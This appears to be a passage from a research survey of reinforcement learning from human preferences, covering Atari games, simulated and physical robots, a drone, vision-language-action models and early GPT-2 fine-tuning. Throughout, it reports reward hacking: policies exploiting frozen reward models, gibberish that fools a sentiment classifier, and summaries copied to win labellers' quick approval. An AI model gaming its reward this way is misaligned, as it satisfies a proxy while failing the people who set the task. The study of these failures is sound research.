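Training with human answers beat training with synthetic labels on only one game and did clearly worse on three. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, which mattered little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. They also judged clips by goals other than the score, so a reward model can predict their answers correctly and still lead the policy to a lower score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive.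 In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the policy sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

To test whether a good reward model stays good, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though the reward model was finished from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the model scored too highly. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. When labelling continued during training, this behaviour appeared in new clips, and people or the program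 could mark it down.

### Learning from a ranking made in advance

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) nevertheless reports good results with a reward learned entirely before the policy began training. Its method, T-REX, uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward that makes the demonstrations look optimal, so it has trouble doing better than they do. T-REX instead fits a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher scores.

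Suppose three recordings show a robot travelling 10, 20 and 30 metres before it falls, ranked in that order from worst to best. A reward for distance fits this ranking and would be higher still for a robot that travels 40 metres, so a policy trained on that reward can outperform the best recording. T-REX converts the ranking into pairs and uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as Christiano's group, summing predicted rewards over parts of the recordings.

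On several Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX still worked with a modest number of ranking errors. It also worked without human rankings when they recorded another program learning a task and assumed that its later attempts were better. *TROFI* (2025) applies the idea to a fixed dataset in which only some trajectories are ranked. It learns a reward from those and uses it to score every step in the dataset.

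T-REX's success depends on the trend in the recordings continuing beyond the best one. If the robot that travelled 30 metres had also swung its arms the most, a reward for arm-swinging would explain the ranking equally well, and the ranking alone would not show which reward was right.

### Fewer labels with PEBBLE

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, kept the questions going during training but tried to get more out of each answer. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, changed two things about Christiano's method. The first concerns the beginning, when a random policy produces twitching that is hard to judge. PEBBLE has the policy explore on its own before anyone answers a question. For each state $s$, it receives an artificial reward

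$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest of the states it has visited so far. If that neighbour is 2 units away, the reward is 0.69, and if it is half a unit away, the reward is −0.69. The policy therefore seeks out unfamiliar states, and the first clips that people see are more varied.

The second change is to reuse old experience. An algorithm that stores everything the policy has done and learns from it repeatedly needs much less practice, but the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model. PEBBLE recalculates them all whenever the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues had done something similar by scoring each stored step again whenever their algorithm sampled it. In a test with a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

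With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward for a simulated cheetah, walker and four-legged robot. On these tasks, a reimplementation of Christiano's method did not match the same method trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. Four of these tasks allowed 2,500 to 10,000 labels, and the other two allowed 25,000 or 50,000. At the speed of Christiano's contractors, a person would take 40 to 70 hours to give 50,000 labels.

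When the researchers answered the questions themselves, they needed far fewer. They taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 queries and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They also corrected a hand-written reward that gave the maximum score to a policy that walked on only one leg. A policy trained with 200 human answers walked on two. The 50 queries for a backflip are weak evidence of an improvement on Christiano's 900, because neither group measured how good its backflips were or looked for the smallest number of queries that would work.

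### What happens when the teacher makes mistakes

Nearly all of these numbers came from programs that never make a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test how much this matters. It has six simulated teachers, one perfect and five that each depart from perfection in one way:

- One makes random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.
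- One declines to compare two clips that both contain little of the desired behaviour.
- One declares a tie when two clips have nearly the same reward.
- One is short-sighted and gives each step 90% of the weight of the step after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten count for about two thirds of the total.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the reimplementation of Christiano's method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. A 10% error rate is at the upper end of what Ibarz and colleagues measured in people. Christiano's remedy, which is to assume that one answer in ten is random, made little difference when Lee and colleagues tried it with PEBBLE on the walker.

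The poor results with Bradley–Terry errors are more surprising, because the reward model assumes errors of exactly this kind. The noise presumably still did harm because a noisy answer carries less information and the number of questions stayed the same.

On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions led to better results than perfect answers. A perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, so the reward model may end up fitting differences that hardly matter. Ibarz and colleagues had seen something like this in Enduro, where their program marked a clip as better even if it scored only one more point. The reward model fitted many of those labels poorly but learned to recognise crashes, and the policy drove well.

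The five imperfect teachers give researchers a common test, though none of them models a real person, who may be careless, short-sighted and undecided within the same hour. Later work on learning from noisy preferences, such as *RIME* (2024), reuses several of these teachers.

### How many labels, and for how long?

By 2021, these experiments had shown that comparisons can replace a hand-written reward for deep networks in simulation, often with only a few hours of human time. They were much less helpful to someone with a new task. Ibarz and colleagues compared the scores they got without demonstrations with those of Christiano's group, but Christiano's group had used A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, while Ibarz's had used DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action. All the labels in this comparison were synthetic.

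| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On Qbert, adding labels more than doubled A2C's score but lowered DQN's. On Enduro, no number of labels in the table helped A2C, while DQN did well with the smaller number. Some of these differences may be chance, since each score rests on only a few runs. But the number of labels needed depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. It also varied between apparently similar robots. Christiano's method had come close to true-reward training with 700 labels on one simulated cheetah and walker, but fell short with 2,100 on a different cheetah and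 walker.

Choosing better queries might have reduced the number of comparisons needed, but the evidence was mixed. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing them by disagreement between networks worked no better than choosing at random, and it slowed training. With PEBBLE, choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot and the harder arm tasks, but not on the cheetah or the walker. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) calls the choice of queries an important research challenge.

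No one could predict how long labels would remain useful, either. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. Ibarz's contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, while the policy took another 1.2 million steps, and this was still frequent enough to prevent persistent reward hacking. T-REX worked without new labels.

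Ibarz and colleagues could partly explain afterwards why some frozen reward models failed. The models matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games a policy can exploit badly timed rewards. But they could not identify those games beforehand. All the frozen models came from successful runs, so a reward model that worked well for training one policy could still fail when used to train another.

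## How well does preference learning work on physical robots now?

Only a few studies have run policies trained with deep reward models on physical robots, and most of the training took place in a simulator or on stored recordings. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, still describe real-world use as limited, though they see growing interest. If a policy trained in simulation works on a robot, it can handle real motors and sensors, but a person could not necessarily have trained it on the robot itself, where every attempt takes real time and can break something.

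### Drawing a reward over a video

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest early effort on hardware. People at DeepMind watched a recorded attempt and drew a curve showing how close the robot seemed to its goal at each moment, from 0 to 1, instead of comparing pairs of clips. One person could label hundreds of frames per minute this way.

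Annotators agreed well on which moments of an attempt were better than others but used the scale differently, so the reward model learned to rank frames from the same attempt. If the annotator's curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model's reward had to be at least 0.1 higher. Suppose the curve is at 0.3 when the gripper is above a block and at 0.6 when it has closed around it, and the model predicts 0.40 and 0.45. The predicted gap of 0.05 is 0.05 less than the required 0.1, so the loss is 0.05. A second rule pushed the reward above 0.9 for frames in which the task was complete and below 0.7 for all others. An attempt of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs of frames, so one curve yields many comparisons even if most pairs are too similar to count.

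The researchers then used the trained reward model to score all the robot's stored recordings, including those made for other tasks. They trained a policy on the scored recordings without moving the arm, then tested it on the real robot.

| Task | Attempts with a drawn curve | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | Objects never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a green block | 894 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
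| Stack green on red | 1,201 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Lift a cloth | 585 | 74% | – | – |

The block percentages each come from ten starting positions, so 80% means eight successes. The cloth figure comes from 50 trials with random starting positions.

The success depended heavily on the stored recordings, about 193 hours for the two block tasks. When Cabi and colleagues trained a policy only on recordings of its own task, it failed every trial in five of the six test conditions and succeeded in one of ten trials in the sixth. Early policies also behaved in ways that the reward model scored too highly. Annotators drew curves for those attempts and the researchers retrained, usually two or three times per task. Continued labelling had similarly prevented persistent reward hacking in the Atari games.

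In one experiment, the policy learned on the robot itself. The arm had to plug a USB key into a computer using only images from a camera on its wrist. People drew curves for 100 demonstrations at the start and for about 65 more attempts during training. The success rate, averaged over three runs, passed 80% within eight hours.

The method suits tasks in which a robot moves steadily towards a goal. Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to draw a curve for walking, which repeats the same cycle, or for a task in which speed matters.

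### Reusing comparisons from other tasks

PEBBLE needed up to 50,000 synthetic labels to learn a single simulated arm task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reasoned that a robot that has already learned to open drawers and windows should need fewer labels to learn to open a door. They trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, using an algorithm that looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task's comparisons produce accurate predictions.

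On six new simulated tasks, the method used a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget and reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of them. That budget counts only labels for the new tasks. The method also used 1.5 million comparisons from earlier tasks (ten tasks, 25 variations of each, 6,000 comparisons per variation), which were easy to collect because a program labelled them using the true rewards.

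The method needed few enough new labels for people to supply them, and Hejna and Sadigh had people do so for four simulated tasks. Sessions lasted between 22 minutes and an hour, including training time. The resulting policy could close a window, which PEBBLE could not learn to do from the same number of labels. It did less well at closing a door, because the earlier tasks had taught the reward model to favour grasping the handle, even though slamming the arm into the door was enough to close it.

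The program chose pairs of clips on which its networks disagreed, and in these sessions the two clips often looked identical to a person, a problem that doesn't show up with synthetic labels. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and included more randomly chosen ones. In a test with four users on a reaching task, performance began to decline when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

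The researchers used human labels only in simulated tasks. To test on a real Franka Panda arm, they trained policies in simulation to reach a point or push a block to a point, then measured how far from the goal the arm or block ended up.

| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
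| Push, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The few-shot method came closer to the goal every time. But Hejna and Sadigh counted a reach as successful within 2.5 cm of the goal and a push within 5 cm, and all the average distances were larger than that.

### Teaching a drone to loop

Merk's group at the University of Zurich worked with a 220-gram drone. Its main task was the powerloop, a vertical loop that the drone repeats without stopping. The researchers first wrote a reward by hand, which gave points for speed along a circle and deducted points for leaving the vertical plane and for jerky commands. They used this reward to train a policy for comparison and to generate synthetic labels.

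Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), changes the formula that connects rewards to choices. Five networks each predict a reward for every step of a clip. Their average gives the expected reward, and the spread of their predictions, measured by the standard deviation, gives its uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives each clip $i$ a total reward $\mu_i$ with a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

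$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Suppose the first clip's expected reward is higher by 1.0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. If both are 2, it is only 0.64. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.73 in both cases. When the person picks the second clip, the loss is about 2.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so a surprising answer changes the reward model less where its networks already disagree.

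If all five networks agreed, the formula would treat every comparison as nearly certain. To prevent this, an extra term in the loss keeps the average standard deviation near 0.05. Before each retraining, the program also resets the network that did worst at predicting the newest answers.

Finally, REC gives the policy a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which encourages it to try unfamiliar manoeuvres. The KL penalty on language models does roughly the opposite. The bonus is less risky here because new labels keep arriving during training.

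Merk and colleagues added these parts one at a time, with 1,000 synthetic labels. The scores below are the hand-written reward for the drone and the standard task reward for a simulated walker, each given as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Training method | Simulated walker | Simulated drone |
|---|---|---|
| True or hand-written reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |
| Standard preference learning | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
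| + uncertainty in the loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| + bonus for disagreement | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| + resetting the worst network (full REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

On the drone, REC reached 88.4% of the score of the policy trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for standard preference learning. Merk and colleagues credit the new loss and the bonus with the largest individual gains, but on the drone, adding the bonus almost halved the score, and the big improvement came with resetting. Scores varied so much between runs that three runs are too few to show which parts mattered. Even REC's full 144-point advantage over standard preference learning is smaller than the standard deviation of the standard method's runs.

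In the human test, one person was asked 1,064 questions about clips lasting 1.25 seconds, skipped 64 and gave 1,000 usable labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the labels agreed with the hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, although the same person had designed that reward. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to express as a reward for each step.

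The figure may exaggerate the reward's faults. The program had picked many of the pairs because its networks disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to be close calls. There was also only one annotator, so the disagreement between the reward and the annotator could partly reflect inconsistent answers. The researchers add that a viewer cannot see energy use or rotation rates, and that the viewer's judgment depends on the camera angle.

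The researchers trained all the policies in simulation, then flew them on the real drone without further training. Those trained on the hand-written reward, on synthetic labels and on human labels all completed continuous powerloops, including the one from standard preference learning. A policy trained on human preferences can therefore work on hardware, but the flights don't show that REC flies better than the simpler standard method. The researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight, a manoeuvre for which they had written no reward, using only human answers and the training settings from the loop. The drone flew it successfully.

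### Preference training for robots that follow instructions

Much recent robotics research uses vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction, such as to put a white box into a black pot, and produce the robot's next movement. These models usually learn by imitating successful demonstrations. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained one such model, OpenVLA, further on comparisons between good and bad attempts.

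GRAPE applies the DPO loss to whole attempts by adding up the log-ratios of all the actions in each attempt. Training then raises the probability of the better attempt's actions relative to the worse one's. The original DPO compares single steps in this setting, but a step that looks poor may still belong to a successful attempt.

A program, rather than a person, ranks the attempts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, divides the task into stages, such as grasping and placing. Another model picks out important points in the scene, and a language model writes a formula for the penalty at each stage, for example the distance between the gripper and the box. The program scores each attempt by combining these penalties with whether the attempt succeeded and the probability the policy assigned to it. It then pairs the best attempts with the worst, trains the policy on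 these pairs, and collects new attempts.

Zhang and colleagues ran 300 trials on a physical robot across 30 tasks. Some tasks resembled those in training, while others had new objects, backgrounds, actions or wording.

| Model | Success on familiar tasks | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, imitation only | 45% | 32.3% |
| OpenVLA, step-by-step DPO | 50% | 39.3% |
| GRAPE | 67.5% | 50.3% |

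GRAPE's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than imitation's overall, but half of its attempts still failed. In simulation, the relative improvement in success rate was 46% on one set of tasks but only 7% on another.

Changing the cost formulas changes the behaviour the robot learns. On the real robot, the imitation-only model had a collision rate of 53%. Training with a formula that emphasised safety lowered this to 30%. Training for efficiency reduced the number of steps but raised the collision rate slightly, to 58%.

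Later projects also use preference learning but get the preferences from different sources. *NORA-1.5* (2025) describes a model trained with preference rewards based partly on a world model, which learns to predict the results of the robot's actions. *VISTA* (2026) uses preferences about how well a movement follows a track, aiming to make the robot's actions depend more closely on its camera images.

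### Machines that judge images

A vision-language model can also answer the comparison questions directly. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the model receives two images of the robot's work and a sentence describing the goal. It first describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks the better one or reports no clear difference. The program discards undecided pairs and uses the model's answers on the rest in place of human answers in PEBBLE.

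The judge compares images because its numerical scores, like people's, are noisy. Wang and colleagues report that comparisons produced better policies than raw scores from the same model. The seven tasks, all simulated, included folding a cloth and moving a glass without spilling water, where a programmer would struggle to describe the state in numbers.

A single image also leaves out motion, which was almost all that Merk's annotator judged. The image can show whether a cloth is folded but not whether the arm jerked it into place. The method assumes that a task's progress is visible in an image or a sequence of images.

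*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses the same procedure on stored data. A vision-language model compares images from past recordings, a reward model trained on those comparisons labels every step, and the policy learns from the labels without new practice. The method is similar to that of Cabi's group, except that the vision-language model replaces the people who drew the curves.

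Other researchers skip comparisons and reward the robot according to how closely an image matches a written description of the goal. *Preference VLM* (2025) argues that such a reward is often too coarse for handling objects. The reward did not rise steadily as the task neared completion, even for an expert's successful attempt. The paper proposes adjusting the vision-language model with human feedback, so people still supply some of the labels.

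### What laboratories use instead

Demonstrations remain the usual starting point for vision-language-action models. They provide a complete movement to copy, with no reward model that a policy could exploit. But Zhang and colleagues point out that experts may have had different goals, such as speed or caution, and the recordings do not show which. About 15% of the human demonstrations in Cabi's data also failed to complete the task.

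Correcting a robot while it operates addresses the mistakes it actually makes. Cabi's operators could take control at any moment and hand it back. Most of the human-controlled recordings came from these interventions, which took less effort than full demonstrations. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) combines corrections with preference learning by turning interventions into training data.

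Another option is to detect only whether the robot succeeded, which is enough for some tasks. Cabi and colleagues cite a system that learned to grasp, a task whose reward is easy to engineer, from over 580,000 attempts on seven robots. Success is a less useful signal when it matters how the robot moves. Hejna and Sadigh trained a simulated cheetah to run at a particular speed. Their method, using 200 comparisons, did better than one that learned from 200 examples of successful states, even when the examples came from an expert policy.

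GRAPE's simulated tests allow a more direct comparison. The reported gains imply that imitation alone succeeded about 30% of the time. Pairing any successful attempt with any failed one raised this to 35%, and using the full ranking raised it to 43%. The finer preferences helped only when the ranking also included whether each attempt had succeeded. Without that signal, the success rate fell to 34%, the largest loss from removing any one part.

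### Why robotics has moved more slowly

A language model can write thousands of answers in the time a robot takes to make one attempt. Cabi and colleagues note that nobody can speed up data collection on a real robot, whereas one game-playing system practised the equivalent of 180 years per day. Merk's policies trained for 30 million steps in simulation. The real drone receives 50 commands per second, so the same training would take about a week of uninterrupted flight, and the early policies would crash often.

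Each comparison also needs two attempts, preferably from the same starting point. A language model can easily answer the same prompt twice, and a simulator can restore a scene exactly, but on a physical robot somebody has to put the objects back. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* describes GRAPE's requirement for paired attempts under the same conditions as infeasible in the real world. GRAPE's own hardware tests suggest that paired attempts are feasible in a laboratory, but they may well be infeasible in a busy kitchen.

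Unlike a bad summary shown to a reader for judgment, a bad movement can break the robot or whatever is near it. Cabi's group confined the gripper to a small workspace, stopped some attempts early for safety and, in the USB task, used a separate controller to limit force. These restrictions also limit what the policy can try, and therefore which behaviors people can compare.

Judging the attempts also takes time. Zhang and colleagues write that few researchers had fine-tuned vision-language-action models with human preferences, partly because annotation is slow. Short clips are quick to watch, but Hejna and Sadigh's users could not always tell them apart.

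Researchers who expect faster progress aim to reuse data and reward models across many tasks. Cabi's group could reuse all its old recordings for a new task after people had labelled a small part of them. Hejna and Sadigh argue that robots will increasingly learn tasks related to ones they already know, so reward models should rarely need to be trained from scratch. They expect their method to lose its advantage when a new task is very different. GRAPE and RL-VLM-F instead reduce human labelling, and their judgments should become more accurate as vision-language models improve. Both methods still need the robot to practise. GRAPE collects new attempts in every round of training, and RL-VLM-F uses a simulator for practice that would be slow and risky on a real arm.

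## What did the first experiments on fine-tuning language models find?

Researchers who trained text generators by reinforcement learning avoided most of the obstacles that slow robotics, because a bad sentence doesn't damage anything, but they still needed a good reward. For summaries they usually used ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser this way in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 38.3 to 41.2, but people's ratings of its readability fell from 6.8 to 4.2 out of 10, mostly because the summaries tended to end in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) instead learned a reward from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries. On summaries outside the training data, the learned reward had a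 rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for versions of ROUGE. They then trained one summariser on each reward. Three readers rated summaries of only 20 articles, giving an average of 2.20 out of 3 to the summariser trained on the learned reward and 1.75 to the one trained on ROUGE.

Even with a better reward, the policy can drift into text that nobody would write. Paulus and colleagues restored readability to 7.0 by mixing the ROUGE reward with ordinary next-word training. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a KL penalty for the same purpose. They started with a network that had learned melodies from 30,000 songs and rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as staying in key. These rules only partly describe good music, so the penalty kept the network close to the note probabilities it had learned from the songs. The share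 of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the penalty to chatbots. They rewarded signs of enjoyment in people's replies, such as cheerful words and laughter, because users seldom pressed the voting buttons.

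### Picking the best of four texts

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the KL penalty with a reward model trained on human choices and a language model that could already write fluently. The language model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of web pages. The reward model was a separate network that started as a copy of GPT-2. The researchers tried to merge the two networks, hoping that the reward model would benefit from the language model's training. This failed because the language model was trained on two million texts, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples and soon overfitted.

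Labellers hired through the company Scale AI read a prompt and picked the best of four continuations. If they picked text $b$, the loss was

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the four texts rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0. It predicts that the labeller will pick the first text with probability 0.53 and the last with probability 0.07. The loss is 0.63 if the labeller picks the first and 2.63 if they pick the last.

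An earlier version of the experiment had asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as the policy changed. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

### Holding the policy at a chosen distance

Training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler's group therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

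$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

The clip function replaces any value below −0.2 with −0.2 and any above 0.2 with 0.2. Suppose the target is 10 and the divergence has reached 11. The relative error is 0.1, so $\beta$ rises by 1%, which slightly increases the penalty for moving further away. At a divergence of 20, the relative error is 1, but the clip limits it to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by only 2%. $\beta$ would take 35 such steps to double. When the divergence is below the target, $\beta$ falls.

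The researchers first tested the method with a classifier in place of the human labellers. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and it always picked the most positive continuation. With a smaller GPT-2 and 20,000 to 60,000 of these synthetic labels, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. Because the true reward was known, the researchers could also estimate the highest possible reward at a given divergence. After two million practice texts, the policy's reward was still well below that maximum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

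Without the penalty, the policy wrote gibberish. It answered three unrelated prompts with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave such output an average score of about 8, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence that a text is positive. With a bonus for varied output, the policy still wrote gibberish, though it was more varied. The classifier itself served as the true reward here, so the high scores did not come from errors in a learned reward model. The classifier had been trained on real reviews, which did not teach it to give low scores to strings of cheerful words.

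Jaques and colleagues had seen a similar failure in their chatbots. Their reward included points for asking questions, and a bot trained without the penalty asked one in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible, polite sentences and received better ratings than those trained without it. They also drew more positive reactions from users than the chatbot from which training had started, but their ratings were no higher than that chatbot's.

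A bug in Ziegler's code reversed the goal while leaving the language natural. It flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Presumably the two changes cancelled out for the penalty, so the policy maximised $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and stayed close to ordinary English. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run.

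### Happier and more vivid prose

In the first tests with people, the policy continued short excerpts from books. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The controller's target divergence was 10 in the first task and 6 in the second. One excerpt ends with three characters walking up to a constable at a police station counter. In one continuation by untuned GPT-2, a character asks to speak to an officer. After training for positive sentiment, the model wrote that the constable stood up and smiled, pleased to see them.

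Labellers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to untuned GPT-2 in 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. (In their introduction, Ziegler and colleagues give a single figure of 86%.) For sentiment, labellers also preferred it in 77% of excerpts to a policy trained on the review classifier, so the human choices had taught the policy something about happy prose that the classifier did not capture. Training on 20,000 choices brought almost no further improvement.

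Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pretrained language model learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. They warn that labellers from the same company both provided the training labels and judged the policies. The win rates therefore measure how well a policy satisfied these labellers, whose preferences may have differed from the researchers'.

### Summaries that copied

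The difference mattered for summaries. Ziegler's group trained policies on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using up to 60,000 human choices per policy. They started from GPT-2 without prior fine-tuning and did not use the reference summaries that came with the texts. The table gives the share of 1,024 texts on which at least two of three labellers preferred the policy trained on 60,000 choices.

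| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The 2019 language model seemed to write better summaries than people did but worse ones than a program that copies the first three sentences. The explanation is that the policy had mostly learned to copy too. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, gives the share of summary sentences that were not in the source, and the copying rates below are calculated from those figures. The researchers themselves judged accuracy on 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

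| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation only | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human choices only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The policy copied selectively. It began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% of those for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:". It also skipped greetings in Reddit posts. Untuned GPT-2 rarely copied such openings either, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show that the reward model had learned more than a preference for copied text.

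The ROUGE ranking differed from the labellers'. On both datasets, the policy trained only on human choices scored lower than the one trained only by imitation, and the policy trained with both methods scored highest. Yet labellers preferred the copying policy, trained only on human choices, to the combined one on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. Böhm's learned reward had also lowered ROUGE while raising human ratings. The ratings were the better guide in that case, but here the researchers did not fully trust either measure.

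### Why copying won

Copying sentences from the text is an easy way to make a summary accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalize summaries containing information that was not in the text and, for news, quotations that did not appear there word for word, but the instructions did not cover copying. Untuned GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and those sentences were usually true, while most of the sentences it wrote itself were not. Labellers would therefore tend to pick the copies, the reward model would score copying highly, and training would make it more frequent.

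This explains the policy's behaviour but not why labellers preferred copied text to human summaries. A few of the Reddit references were poor (one reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic"), but the researchers found them accurate overall and thought they conveyed the main message better than the copied text did. They suspected that labellers were saving time, since a copied sentence is easy to recognise, while checking a paraphrase requires reading the source carefully. According to OpenAI, labellers could work very fast by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

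The researchers did not run a comparison, such as telling a second group of labellers to penalise copying, so their results don't show how much of the copying came from the instructions and how much from shortcuts. The starting model also mattered. On Reddit, untuned GPT-2 and the imitation-trained model copied about equally often. After training on human choices, the model that started from untuned GPT-2 copied 71% of its sentences, while the one that started from the imitation-trained model copied 6%. Perhaps imitation had made long exact copies so improbable that the KL penalty outweighed their reward, but nobody measured this.

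### Labels collected before or during training

For summaries, the labellers kept comparing new texts while the policy trained. Labels arrived fastest at the beginning, with three quarters of those planned for the training period due by its midpoint. The researchers trained the reward model before the policy began training and retrained it 19 times afterwards.

Ziegler and colleagues compared this online procedure with an offline one, in which labellers made all 60,000 choices between texts by untuned GPT-2. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's on 65% of news articles. For Reddit, the researchers report 71% in their introduction but 64% in their table of results. The two procedures did equally well on the style tasks, and the researchers suggest this may be because style needs so little data. Offline labels cover little of what a copying policy writes,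 a problem theorists later analysed.

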